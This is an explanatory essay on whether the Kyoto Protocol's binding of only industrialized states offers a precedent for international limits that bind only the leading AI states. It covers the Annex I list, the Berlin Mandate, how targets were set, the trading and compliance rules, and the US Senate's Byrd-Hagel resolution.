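# The Kyoto Protocol's Annex I limits as a precedent for binding only the leading AI states

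## What is a leader-only limit, and where did Annex I come from?

The Kyoto Protocol is a climate treaty that governments adopted in Japan in December 1997. It set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized states but none on those of developing states, including China and India. Its last period of limits ended in 2020. Its record bears on whether AI limits would last if the leading AI states bound themselves first, and whether this would satisfy the states that see such limits as a way of keeping them behind.

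Those states make the entrenchment charge, which is that safety limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would lock in the present ranking of states. The states ahead when the limits begin would stay ahead, and all the others would have to follow rules that the leaders wrote.

Several governments came close to this charge at the United Nations in September 2026, in statements collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". His Indian counterpart, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted rules that every state had had the chance to shape. Changing which states are bound first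 would not meet her objection, because it is about who writes the rules.

The Chinese version is blunter. On September 12, Dario Amodei, who heads the US company Anthropic, called for the leading AI laboratories to slow down. Within days, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported Chinese experts' view that such talk served to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), whose title likens the proposal to a banquet laid as a trap, argued that a joint slowdown would need model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside verification. American industry standards for these could become the international template, leaving China less room to catch up.

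A limit that binds only the leaders leaves the followers unrestricted and gives them time to catch up, so it can look like a natural first step. But it is also fragile, because the bound states have more reason to leave each year as the others gain on them. Kyoto is the obvious large test of that trade-off. It put numerical limits on the economy-wide emissions of nearly forty states while their competitors had none, and its results are now known. Few if any other cases are comparable. Rajamani (2013), in *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime*, describes Kyoto's form of leadership by developed countries as unique in international law.

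### Leader-only and leader-first

A leader-only limit binds only the states most advanced in an activity and sets no date or condition for binding others. A leader-first limit also starts with those states, but it extends to others on a stated date or when a stated condition is met.

A single clause can separate a leader-only limit from a leader-first one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, measured in computing operations, and check compliance by tracking AI chips. A simpler treaty that capped training runs only in those two countries would set a leader-only limit. The limit would become leader-first if the treaty also required any other state to take on the same cap once its largest training run reached half the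 permitted size. On the day it entered into force, either version would bind the same two states to the same cap.

The two versions start to differ when a third state reaches the threshold. Under the leader-first treaty, that state already knows its obligations because it agreed to the rule before the rule restricted it. If the treaty is leader-only, somebody has to persuade the state to give up its exemption just when the exemption has become valuable.

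Governments presented Kyoto as the first step toward a wider effort. Its parent treaty says developed countries should take the lead, which implies that others will follow. But Kyoto had no rule for extending its limits to other countries, so in practice it was leader-only. Two earlier decisions largely explain this: a list drawn up in 1992 and an instruction given to negotiators in 1995.

### The 1992 convention and its list

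The Kyoto Protocol's parent treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations in December 1990, and states began signing the treaty at the Rio de Janeiro summit in June 1992. Its stated aim (United Nations, 1992) is to stabilize greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. The parties should reach that level within a time that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, protects food production and allows sustainable economic development.

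The convention requires every party to keep an inventory of its emissions, run programmes to limit them and cooperate on research and technology. The parties listed in Annex I must also adopt policies that limit their emissions, and report on them "with the aim of returning" to 1990 levels. The target year, 2000, comes from a neighbouring paragraph, which only recognizes that such a return by the end of the decade would help. *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history from IISD, a Canadian-based research institute, describes the return to 1990 levels by 2000 as a requirement. The wording is too loose for that, and the same history says the absence of legally binding targets helped governments to agree on the convention at all.

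Annex I named 35 states and the European Economic Community. Eleven of the 35 are footnoted as countries in transition to a market economy: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, the three Baltic states and five of their neighbours in central and eastern Europe. The other 24 are also listed in Annex II, whose members must pay the full agreed cost of developing states' reporting and the agreed extra cost of those states' climate measures, and must help them with technology.

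Annex I followed political groupings as they stood in 1992, not a formula. Article 1 defines nine terms, but "developed country" is not one of them. The 24 paying states are the same 24 that Morrissey (1996), in *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for the US Congress, lists as members of the OECD, the club of industrialized market economies. The other Annex I states came from the former Soviet bloc. Turkey was included because it belonged to the OECD, while Singapore, which was already far richer per head, was left out.

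Annex I listed states without giving a criterion for membership, so no state was added automatically. The convention provided two routes onto Annex I duties, and both required the consent of the state in question. Article 4(2)(f) required the parties to review the lists by the end of 1998 and consider amendments, "with the approval of the Party concerned". Article 4(2)(g) let any other state volunteer by notifying the UN that it intended to be bound. An exempt state could therefore grow as rich as Japan or emit as much as the United States and still choose whether to join.

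### Two grounds for going first

The list is based on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states share a duty to act, but how much each should do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. Rajamani recounts that governments had endorsed the principle at a world climate conference in 1990. Article 3(1) of the convention makes it a guideline. Parties should protect the climate in line with these responsibilities and their "respective capabilities", and "accordingly" the developed countries should take the lead.

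That "accordingly" rests on both past contribution, since the industrialized states put most of the gas into the air, and ability to pay. In 1992 both grounds pointed to roughly the same countries, so negotiators could agree that those countries should lead without agreeing on why. They never settled the reason. IISD notes that states accepted the developed countries' lead while disputing whether it followed from historical responsibility, stronger capabilities or both.

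How long an exemption should last depends a great deal on whether it is based on ability to pay or on past contribution. Ability to pay can change within a generation. An economy growing at 7 percent a year doubles in about a decade, and a state exempt because it is poor should expect to lose the exemption as it stops being poor. Past contribution changes much more slowly, since a country's share of all emissions since the industrial revolution barely moves from one year to the next. A state exempt on that ground can become wealthy and a large emitter and still consistently argue that others owe more. Ability to pay therefore favors a leader-first limit, while past contribution alone can support something close to a leader-only limit for many decades.

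The two ways of counting emissions can give very different shares. The convention's preamble states, without giving figures for 1990, that the largest share of both historical and current emissions came from developed countries, that emissions per head in developing countries were still relatively low, and that the developing countries' share would grow. IISD attributes three-quarters of cumulative emissions to developed countries, but only half of annual emissions by the early 2000s, when emissions in developing countries were growing twice as fast. The developed countries' annual share around 1990 was therefore probably well above half. A footnote in Morrissey puts the OECD's share alone at about three-quarters of global emissions in the mid-1990s, which is probably too high because it is hard to reconcile with the later figure of one half for all developed countries.

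Growth in developing states' emissions did not weaken the argument, because the convention had already accepted that growth. The preamble says that their energy use will need to grow. Article 4(7) calls development and ending poverty their "first and overriding priorities", and makes the extent of their climate action depend on whether developed countries deliver the promised money and technology.

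### The Berlin Mandate

The parties to the convention held their first conference in Berlin, from March 28 to April 7, 1995. They had to review whether the Annex I aim was strong enough, and concluded that it was not. They disagreed about what should replace it, and in particular whether developing states would also have to commit to reductions.

Developing states refused, and India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* summarizes their reasons. They said the Annex I countries were historically responsible for the problem. Developing states had limited resources and a smaller share of the blame, so they argued that development and the eradication of poverty had to come first. They also said they were less able to pay for reductions. Many of them had an underlying worry that a binding limit on emissions would cap their development, a view that IISD finds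 was still current in the 2000s.

Developing countries were also wary of how rich states planned to do their part. The United States wanted credit at home for emission cuts it financed abroad. According to Morrissey, the Group of 77, the negotiating bloc of some 130 developing countries, criticized this as a way for industrialized countries to avoid domestic reductions, although some members welcomed the investment. The bloc thought leadership meant cutting emissions first and doing so domestically. It had some grounds for suspicion, since ministers conceded in a July 1996 declaration that many Annex I states were having difficulty returning to 1990 levels by 2000, the only numerical aim they had accepted.

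The conference settled the matter in the early hours of its last day. Sweden's chief negotiator chaired the working group on the text, which met almost daily, and later described the talks in *Process and Substance*, a paper from ecbi, an initiative that trains climate negotiators. The resulting decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, opened negotiations on a protocol or other legal instrument for the period after 2000, to be ready for adoption at the parties' third conference in 1997. The new instrument was to set numerical limits and reductions for Annex I states by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. The process would "not introduce any new commitments" for other states, in the text that Morrissey reprints, but would reaffirm their existing general duties.

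On a narrow reading, the exemption covered only one round of talks. The Berlin Mandate left a later round free to bind more states, and a government that wanted to call the arrangement leader-first could point to that. But the mandate named no later round, and it set no level of income or emissions at which an exempt state would become bound. The timing made this worse, because the convention's review of the lists was due by the end of 1998, a year after the protocol. Negotiators were therefore to attach binding limits to the 1992 list before the parties had to reconsider who belonged on it.

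Morrissey reported in October 1996 that many people thought the mandate was flawed because it perpetuated different commitments for different groups of countries. Others objected that the ministers' declaration of that July did not provide for moving developing states into Annex I as their economies and emissions grew. Timothy Wirth, the chief American official on the issue, favoured what he called a developing nation's "graduation to compliance". His State Department colleagues defended the existing division as a practical way to bring developing states into the system of inventories and reports, which might later lead to firmer duties. The US Senate was less willing to wait, and in 1997 it directed its main criticism at the mandate.

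Wirth's idea of graduation did not become a rule. The Kyoto Protocol committed the industrialized states to cut emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels. IISD records that, because developing countries objected, the protocol did not mention even voluntary commitments for them.

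## What did Kyoto require, and of whom?

Annex B of the Protocol lists 38 states and the European Community, and limits each one's average annual emissions from 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of its 1990 emissions. The limit was 92 percent for the European Community and each of its 15 members, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan, 100 for Russia and 108 for Australia. Russia and Australia therefore did not have to cut emissions below their 1990 levels. Two Annex I states, Turkey and Belarus, were not listed because they had not yet joined the parent convention.

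Together the entries amounted to a cut of 5.2 percent, but no state was bound to meet that total. Article 3(1) of the Protocol (United Nations, 1997) obliges each state to keep within its own allowance, "with a view to" an overall cut of at least 5 percent. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), an eyewitness history written for the climate secretariat, records that several industrialized states refused to accept the word "shall" for the collective figure. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the negotiations, wanted the figure included partly because the press and the public would understand a single number.

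### How governments chose their numbers

Depledge (2022), in *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol*, concluded from the negotiating record that it is misleading to the point of caricature to portray the Kyoto targets as imposed on governments. Writers on climate policy often imply this when they contrast a "top-down" Kyoto with the "bottom-up" Paris Agreement. Depledge's earlier history shows how the targets came about.

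The Berlin Mandate required negotiators to set limits but did not specify how to divide the effort. Some governments wanted the same percentage for every industrialized state. Others wanted a formula, and they tended to propose ones that favored themselves. Australia, a large coal exporter, proposed weaker targets for states with growing populations and exports heavy in fossil fuels. Norway and Iceland, which have plenty of hydropower, wanted weaker targets for states with a high share of renewable energy. Brazil proposed dividing the effort according to how much each state had added to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. By the summer of 1997, Estrada had told colleagues that the only way he could envisage differentiating targets was to let the parties negotiate their own.

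The European Union argued for a uniform target while planning to divide its own unevenly among its members. Under its plan of March 1997, Luxembourg would cut emissions by up to 30 percent and Portugal could increase them by up to 40 percent. Australia promptly proposed the same range, from minus 30 to plus 40 percent, for all industrialized states. The EU kept its right to redistribute its target, and in June 1998 its members agreed on limits ranging from a 28 percent cut for Luxembourg to a 27 percent increase for Portugal.

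Governments hardly discussed the level of the targets until the last days in Kyoto. On December 8 Estrada gave them until 3 p.m. the next day to submit their numbers. None did so officially, so he drew up a list himself from earlier pledges and what he had heard of the latest positions. He put the EU at a cut of 8 percent, about halfway between its own proposal of 15 percent and the American proposal of no cut. The list went out that evening, and within two hours delegations were coming to him about it, some with their ministers.

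In the next draft he left the column blank. Near the end of the final session he invited the industrialized states to bring their figures to the podium, and the secretariat copied them into the annex. The conference adopted them without debate, although Iceland said its target, a 10 percent increase, was unattainable.

| Party | Earlier proposal | Chairman's list, December 9 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
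| European Union | −15% | −8% | −8% |
| United States | 0% | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −5%, varying by state | −4.5% | −6% |
| Canada | −3% | −5% | −6% |
| Russia | 0% | −5% | 0% |
| Australia | no formal figure | +5% | +8% |

The proposals in the second column are only roughly comparable with the rest of the table, because the EU and Japanese proposals covered three gases and the final targets covered six.

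All but nine parties ended with the target on chairman Estrada's list, so governments did not simply choose their own numbers. The EU had wanted a larger cut, but it refused to do more than its main competitors. Canada, Japan, Norway and the United States accepted stronger targets than Estrada had listed for them. But he could not hold anyone to his list, and Australia, Hungary, Poland, Russia and Ukraine all got the easier targets they wanted. Russia and Ukraine, whose economies had shrunk since 1990, received a large surplus of allowances, which critics called "hot air".

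President George W. Bush later complained that the targets were "arbitrary and not based upon science". He had a point about the method, because no formula determined them. But the targets were hardly imposed, since the states that had to meet them had agreed to them.

### From a percentage to an allowance

The treaty turns each percentage into an assigned amount, the total that a state may emit over the whole commitment period. For the first period, this amount is base-year emissions times the percentage times five. Take a state that emitted 100 million tonnes (Mt) in 1990 and has an entry of 93 percent. It may emit an average of 93 Mt a year, or 465 Mt over the five years. If it emits 490 Mt, it must get credits for the extra 25 Mt from elsewhere.

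This sum covers six gases: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of fluorinated industrial gas. The other five are converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide according to their warming effect, so a state could cut whichever gas was cheapest to reduce. Developing countries at first opposed this pooling and wanted a separate target for each gas, partly because they distrusted the conversion factors. States could use 1995 as the base year for the fluorinated gases, a concession aimed mainly at Japan, and former Soviet-bloc states could ask for a different base year for all their emissions. Changes in forest cover since 1990 also counted, within limits.

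The United States had proposed counting emissions over several years. This would reduce the effect of a cold winter or an economic boom, and would also provide a basis for the emissions trading it wanted. Developing countries held out for single-year targets until the Kyoto conference. They also disliked the American term "budget". According to Depledge, they wanted to avoid any term implying that industrialized states had a right to emit, which led to the term "assigned amount" on December 8.

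Under Kyoto, a bound state that emitted less than its assigned amount could sell the difference or keep it for the next period, so the allowance worked much like property. A generous target therefore gave a bound state something of value, while an exempt state had no allowance to sell.

### Buying the difference

The state that is 25 Mt over its assigned amount can cover the excess in several ways. Under emissions trading (Article 17), it can buy part of another bound state's assigned amount. If a neighbour that also started with 465 Mt sells it 25 Mt, the neighbour is left with 440 Mt and the buyer has 490 Mt. Their combined limit is still 930 Mt.

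Joint implementation (Article 6) ties the transfer to a project. The buyer might pay to modernize a power station in another bound state and take credits for the emissions saved. The host country subtracts the credits from its own assigned amount, which gives it a reason to check them. If the project saved only 15 Mt and the host transferred credits for 25 Mt, the host would have to make up the other 10 Mt itself.

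The Clean Development Mechanism (Article 12) extends the same idea to exempt states. Suppose the buyer pays for wind farms in India and receives 25 Mt of credits. India has no assigned amount from which to subtract them, so the bound states may together emit 25 Mt more than the sum of their limits. This leaves global emissions unchanged only if the wind farms prevented 25 Mt of emissions that would otherwise have occurred. Buyer and seller both gain if the estimate of prevented emissions is too high.

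The treaty's safeguards against this are outside certification, a supervisory board and a requirement that the cuts be additional to any that would have happened anyway. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, so each credit depends on an estimate.

The mechanism gave exempt states a stake in the limits on others, because those limits created the demand for credits. Article 12 also sets aside part of the proceeds to help vulnerable developing countries adapt to climate change. The Protocol's Adaptation Fund is still active, according to AirClim (2025), an environmental group based in Sweden. But the mechanism also gave exempt states a reason to stay exempt. Once a state took on an assigned amount, it would have to subtract every credit it sold from that amount, which it did not have to do while exempt.

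### The duties of exempt states

States outside Annex I had obligations under Kyoto, but no numerical limits on their emissions. Article 10 restated the general duties that every party already had under the 1992 convention, including national programmes to limit emissions and adapt to climate change. It added no new commitments for states outside Annex I, as the Berlin Mandate had required.

Article 10 sets no quantity and no date by which a duty would become stricter, so an exempt state could double its emissions and still comply fully. Even so, the article was one of the last parts of the treaty still being negotiated on the final night, when the bound states were already submitting their emissions targets.

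Exempt states had a large say in how the treaty worked. They voted in the meetings of the parties and held seats on the committee that judged whether the bound states were complying. A state could therefore help govern the limits without accepting one itself. A similar arrangement for AI would partly provide the kind of voice in the rules that Barbados asked for in 2026.

### Starting and changing the limits

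Article 25 set two thresholds for the Protocol's entry into force. At least 55 parties to the convention had to ratify, and they had to include Annex I states that accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Exempt states could meet the first threshold almost by themselves and with little burden, and China and India both joined in August 2002. The second threshold ensured that a few small industrialized countries would not be bound by the limits while their large competitors stayed out.

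No single state could block the treaty under this rule, because even the United States, the largest emitter in the group, had only about 36 percent of the 1990 total. But once the United States stayed out, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified in November 2004. The Protocol entered into force on February 16, 2005, more than seven years after its adoption and less than three years before the first commitment period began.

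Kyoto's limits were hard to change. Annex B covered only 2008 to 2012, and Article 3(9) required an amendment to set limits for any later period. Parties could adopt most amendments by a three-quarters majority if they failed to reach consensus, but an amendment bound only the states that accepted it. Article 21(7) also required the written consent of the state concerned for any change to Annex B, so a majority could not tighten Japan's target or give China one without that country's consent.

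Without a new agreement, the limits would lapse at the end of 2012, while the exemption would continue because it had no end date. The exempt states therefore had much less to lose from a failure to agree than anyone who wanted the limits to last. A leader-first treaty would have reversed that default, so that the limits continued and the exemption expired unless states agreed otherwise.

An earlier draft, Estrada's negotiating text of October 1997, contained a small part of such a rule. Its annex listed criteria for setting targets, including emissions and income per head, that would have applied to any state taking on a limit after the Protocol's adoption. The criteria would not have forced anyone to join, but they would have given newcomers and existing members a common starting point for negotiating the limit. The annex collected all the rival formulas, and Depledge recounts that Estrada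 deleted it when the industrialized states could not agree on one for themselves. A state that wanted to join later would therefore have to negotiate its limit without agreed criteria.

### A penalty taken from the next target

The parties left the question of punishment for later. They adopted the compliance rules in Montreal in December 2005, at their first meeting after the Protocol entered into force (UNFCCC 2005). Expert teams review each bound state's emissions reports and refer any problems to a 20-member compliance committee. Any party can also bring a case against itself or another party. Ten of the committee's members form a facilitative branch, which gives advice and early warnings. The other ten form an enforcement branch, which rules on whether the bound states have met their obligations.

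The enforcement branch has one member from each of the five UN regional groups, one from the small island states, two from Annex I states and two from outside Annex I. This usually gives exempt states six of the ten seats. To prevent them from outvoting the bound states, a ruling without consensus needs three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of both Annex I and non-Annex I members. A disputed case can take about eight months from the first screening to a final decision. The state can then appeal to the full meeting of the parties, but only over its emissions target and only for a denial of due process. The meeting needs a three-quarters vote to send the case back to the branch.

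A state that has emitted too much has 100 days after the experts finish reviewing the last year of the period to buy the credits it lacks. The state in the example can still buy 25 Mt of credits and comply in full. If it does not, the enforcement branch deducts 1.3 times the excess, or 32.5 Mt, from the state's assigned amount for the next period. The state must also submit a plan within three months showing how it will meet its next target, and it cannot sell allowances until it can show that it will meet that target.

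The extra 30 percent works like interest. If the next period also lasts five years, the state in effect borrows 25 Mt and repays 32.5 Mt about five years later, which is about 5.4 percent interest a year. A government that expects credits to become cheaper might consider that a good loan. The ban on selling also adds little pressure, since a state short of allowances has few to sell.

The more serious weakness is that a state that exceeds its limit helps to set its next one. If the other parties want the state to accept a target of 90 percent for the second period, that would give it 450 Mt, or 417.5 Mt after the penalty. But the state can hold out for 96.5 percent. It would then start with 482.5 Mt, lose 32.5 Mt, and have the same 450 Mt that the 90 percent target would have given it without a penalty. The other parties cannot overrule it, because its entry in Annex B needs its written consent.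 It can also refuse a second target altogether, in which case there is no assigned amount to reduce, or leave the treaty on a year's notice, as Canada did after announcing its exit in 2011.

The legal force of the penalties was also doubtful. Under Article 18 of the Protocol, compliance procedures with binding consequences require an amendment. The Montreal meeting adopted the rules by an ordinary decision and postponed consideration of the amendment, which Saudi Arabia had proposed.

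The committee had a more immediate sanction for poor emissions accounting. Another set of draft rules before the Montreal meeting (UNFCCC, 2005) made access to trading and project credits depend on meeting the measurement and reporting requirements. A state that could not account properly for its emissions could lose the access it already had during the commitment period. The committee's report for 2008 (UNFCCC, 2008) includes enforcement decisions on Greece and Canada. These decisions concerned the systems for counting emissions, not whether states had met their limits, because the five-year totals would not be available for years.

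The penalty for excess emissions was a deduction from a state's assigned amount for a later period. The second commitment period ran from 2013 to 2020, and AirClim notes that the parties set no Kyoto targets for later years. A state that exceeded its limit in the second period therefore had no later assigned amount from which the committee could take the penalty.

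## Did the US Senate reject Kyoto because China and India were exempt?

The Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol, because no president submitted it. The 95–0 vote that many accounts describe as its rejection was on a non-binding resolution about what an acceptable treaty would contain. It took place on July 25, 1997, more than four months before governments finished the treaty. The exemption of China and India was probably enough on its own to prevent the Senate from approving the Protocol. But a treaty that bound both countries would probably have failed too, because many senators objected to the cost of any binding limit or doubted that one was needed.

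### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal-mining state of West Virginia, introduced the resolution in June 1997 with Chuck Hagel, a first-year Republican senator from Nebraska. The final text, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), set two conditions for any climate agreement the United States might sign, at Kyoto "or thereafter". If the agreement gave Annex I states new limits, it also had to contain "new specific scheduled commitments" by which developing countries would restrain emissions "within the same compliance period". The agreement also must not result in "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

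The first test contradicted the Berlin Mandate, which had ruled out new commitments for developing countries in the Kyoto talks. The preamble named five of those countries: China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea. Mexico and South Korea had joined the OECD by then, but neither was in Annex I, which consisted mostly of countries that were OECD members in 1992. The preamble also cited a forecast that emissions from developing countries would overtake those of the OECD as early as 2015. That forecast was too cautious, since developing countries' emissions began to outpace those of developed countries in 2005, according to Ben Lieberman (2009) in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

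The Byrd-Hagel resolution expressed an opinion and did not bind the president, who can negotiate and sign a treaty without the Senate. But the president cannot ratify a treaty until two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Byrd and Hagel wanted the American negotiators to know how such a vote would go. Before the debate began, 65 senators had put their names to the resolution, almost twice as many as it takes to block a treaty.

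### What the 95 senators meant

The debate lasted about two hours. The Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) contains statements by 24 senators, who supported the same text for very different reasons.

Byrd thought that human activity was probably warming the planet and that governments should act at once. He said that limits should depend on a country's level of development, so he did not want China to have the same target as the United States. Limits could start modestly and tighten over five, seven or ten years, but they had to be binding from the start. If the treaty exempted developing countries until some future date, he told the Senate, "count me in on the assassination of the treaty". He argued that China was about to build many power stations, and that it would be wasteful to let it build dirty ones and refit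 them later.

John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wanted a treaty, but he read "the same compliance period" more loosely. He thought developing countries should start cutting emissions while the United States was cutting its own, and should accept a binding commitment by a fixed date. But he said a country that lacked money or technology might need two, three, five or more years longer to reach a particular goal. Kerry also said the resolution was consistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied that it was inconsistent and that he had intended it to be, and Kerry corrected himself.

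Other Democrats who favored a treaty also supported the resolution. Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut thought industrialized states could go first, as long as developing countries began making numerical reductions before the period ended. Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico had worried that the resolution called for as much from Gambia as from South Korea. He supported it after Byrd confirmed on the record that it did not call for identical commitments.

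Several Republicans wanted exactly what Byrd had disclaimed. Trent Lott, the majority leader, said the resolution would require developing countries to comply with the same regulations at the same time as the United States. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky asked why countries that were now spared the same emission levels and timetables would ever negotiate later, when they had an overwhelming competitive advantage. Jon Kyl of Arizona had noticed that his colleagues read the text differently. He considered a shared timetable worthless if the American limit was strict and the Chinese one was lax. He voted for the resolution but complained that it did not go far enough.

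Hagel agreed with his cosponsor Byrd on the resolution's text but on little else. He called the need for a treaty "questionable" and the science inconclusive. Kerry and Byrd recommended emissions trading to reduce costs, but Hagel said he opposed it in any form. He also objected to any UN body that could inspect, fine or shut down American companies. James Inhofe of Oklahoma went further and said he would vote against ratification whatever happened to the resolution. Kerry had already said that some cosponsors did not want any treaty.

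The vote was unanimous partly because the text did not specify how much China would have to do, and partly because senators could support it without endorsing a treaty. Senators who wanted strong limits on every country and senators who wanted no limits could therefore both vote yes.

### The claims about jobs

Both sides of the debate worried that industry would move to countries without limits. When Byrd introduced the resolution in June, he warned developing countries against "harboring industrial fugitives" and said West Virginia had already lost too many jobs overseas (Congressional Record, *Senate Resolution 98*, 1997). By July, senators had a range of figures to cite.

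| Origin of the estimate | Claimed effect on the United States | Who cited it |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO, the trade union federation | 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs lost | Hagel, McConnell, Craig Thomas of Wyoming |
| Unnamed "preliminary estimates" | Up to 600,000 jobs lost each year | Wendell Ford of Kentucky |
| No origin given | Just under 2 million jobs lost, most of them moving overseas | Lott |
| Charles River Associates, a consultancy | National output down 3.3 percent and 250,000 jobs lost | Jack Kemp, in an article that Hagel put in the record |
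| Argonne National Laboratory, for the Department of Energy | 200,000 jobs lost in chemicals and 100,000 in steel; all primary aluminum plants could close by 2010 | Frank Murkowski of Alaska |

These figures are far apart, and nobody could have calculated a reliable one in July 1997 because neither the American target nor the rules on emissions trading had been set. The Clinton administration had promised its own economic estimate for more than a year and had just given up on producing one. Hagel reported that Janet Yellen, the president's chief economic adviser, had told a House committee that such an assessment would be futile. Byrd found Argonne's worst case worrying but said it was impossible to judge the effect on particular industries.

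The Argonne study at least described a mechanism, in which limits would raise energy prices in the bound states and companies that use a lot of energy would invest elsewhere. Hagel quoted a draft of the study, which was prepared for the Department of Energy and covered six heavy industries. It predicted that the main effect would be to "redistribute output, employment, and emissions" to countries outside the agreement. Economists could measure this effect, called leakage, only after the limits took effect.

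Binding China would have reduced these losses, since a factory gains less by moving to a country that has its own limit. It would have done much less to protect coal jobs. McConnell said that 25,000 jobs in Kentucky were directly tied to the coal industry, and a limit on American emissions would threaten those jobs whatever China agreed to. Pat Roberts of Kansas made a similar point about farmers, who would pay more for fuel and fertilizer. He cited a university study of a national energy tax Clinton proposed in 1993, which put the cost to Kansas farmers between $1,311 and $4,531, depending on where in the state they farmed.

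The resolution's two tests therefore overlapped. Some of the economic harm senators feared would have come from the exemption, and a wider treaty could have reduced it, but the rest would have come from the American limit itself.

### Clinton signs but does not submit

In December 1997 the negotiators returned from Kyoto with a US target of 7 percent below 1990 emissions and no new limits for developing countries. Byrd wrote to President Bill Clinton within days and gave the Senate his full assessment the next month, in a speech that the Congressional Record (1998) prints with the letter. He said the Protocol met neither test and had "virtually no chance" of winning two-thirds of the Senate. On the first test, he said developing countries had refused binding commitments and China's answer had been an unambiguous "no". On the second, he complained mainly that nobody had shown what the treaty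 would cost.

Byrd did praise the American negotiators for winning emissions trading and credits for projects in developing countries. He thought the United States would need both, because its target meant emitting over 30 percent less in 2008 to 2012 than it otherwise would. He also repeated his offer to let the exempt states take on limits suited to their circumstances and phase them in, provided that the commitments were binding and fell within the same period.

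He advised Clinton to wait, because an early signature might persuade developing countries that the president had "talked tough" but would give in, and they would then resist more stubbornly. Republican leaders worried instead that Clinton would carry out the treaty by regulation without ever submitting it to the Senate. In February 1998 the chief American negotiator, Stuart Eizenstat, assured senators that the administration would not impose binding restrictions on companies "through the backdoor". According to the Washington Examiner's *Et Tu, Kyoto* (1998), Lott, Hagel and Jesse Helms wrote to Clinton on March 3 to ask for his personal assurance.

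The administration signed the Protocol on November 12, 1998, during climate talks in Buenos Aires. This went against the wording of the Byrd-Hagel resolution, under which the United States should not have signed. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998) explained that signing would let the United States keep a strong role in settling the remaining issues. It also called the Protocol "a work in progress" and promised not to submit it to the Senate without "the meaningful participation of key developing countries". A second White House statement (1998) stressed that signing imposed no obligations on the country.

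"Meaningful participation" was a vaguer condition than the Senate's. A voluntary pledge or a program of clean-energy projects could have met it, while the resolution called for scheduled commitments to limit emissions. The administration's efforts did have some results. The day before the US signed, President Carlos Menem announced that Argentina would accept a binding target on the same timetable as the developed countries. Kazakhstan had also pledged to curb its emissions (Lobe, 1998, *U.S. Signs Protocol on Greenhouse Gases*). But the senators' complaint was about China and India, and neither had changed its position. Clinton left office in January 2001 without submitting the treaty.

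### Bush's reasons for withdrawing support

On March 6, 2001, four Republican senators, Hagel, Helms, Larry Craig and Roberts, asked the new president, George W. Bush, for his position. In his reply of March 13, the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), Bush said he opposed Kyoto mainly because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The Byrd-Hagel resolution had set the same two tests, in the same order. Bush then cited the resolution's 95–0 vote to show "a clear consensus" that the Protocol was unfair and ineffective. The letter is the origin, or at least an early and influential example, of the mistaken idea that the Senate had voted on the treaty.

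Bush's figure of 80 percent seems to be the exempt states' share of the world's population. Their share of emissions was much smaller. Max Baucus, a Democrat from Montana, had put it at about 40 percent in the 1997 debate. But that share was growing fast, so Bush's argument did not depend on the 80 percent figure.

Most of Bush's letter to the senators explained why he would not require American power plants to reduce their carbon dioxide emissions, rather than why he rejected Kyoto. He cited a new Department of Energy report, which predicted that such a requirement would push power companies from coal to gas and raise electricity prices significantly. Coal supplied more than half of the country's electricity, and California was short of power. He also referred to the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and its solutions.

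Two weeks later, on March 28, Bush announced that the United States would not implement the Protocol. *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (Coon, 2001), another Heritage Foundation paper, quotes him as refusing to sign an agreement that would "harm our economy and hurt our workers".

Byrd did not welcome this. In a speech that August, *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response*, Byrd (2001) regretted that the United States had "remained on the sidelines" after 178 countries agreed in Bonn on how to implement the Protocol without American help. He still insisted that developing countries accept binding limits, but he argued that only the United States could raise the issue with any chance of success, and he urged Bush to return to the talks with a new proposal. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had just unanimously accepted an amendment by Kerry supporting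 American participation in a revised Kyoto or another binding agreement, on the two familiar conditions.

### Was the exemption decisive?

Ben Lieberman gives the strongest version of the usual explanation, that the United States never ratified Kyoto "because it violated Byrd-Hagel". Even if he is right, this does not single out the exemption as the reason, because he argues that the treaty failed both of the resolution's tests, by exempting developing countries and by threatening serious harm to the US economy. On the second test, he reports a 1998 government estimate that compliance would cost $100 billion to $397 billion a year, roughly 1 to 4 percent of national output at the time.

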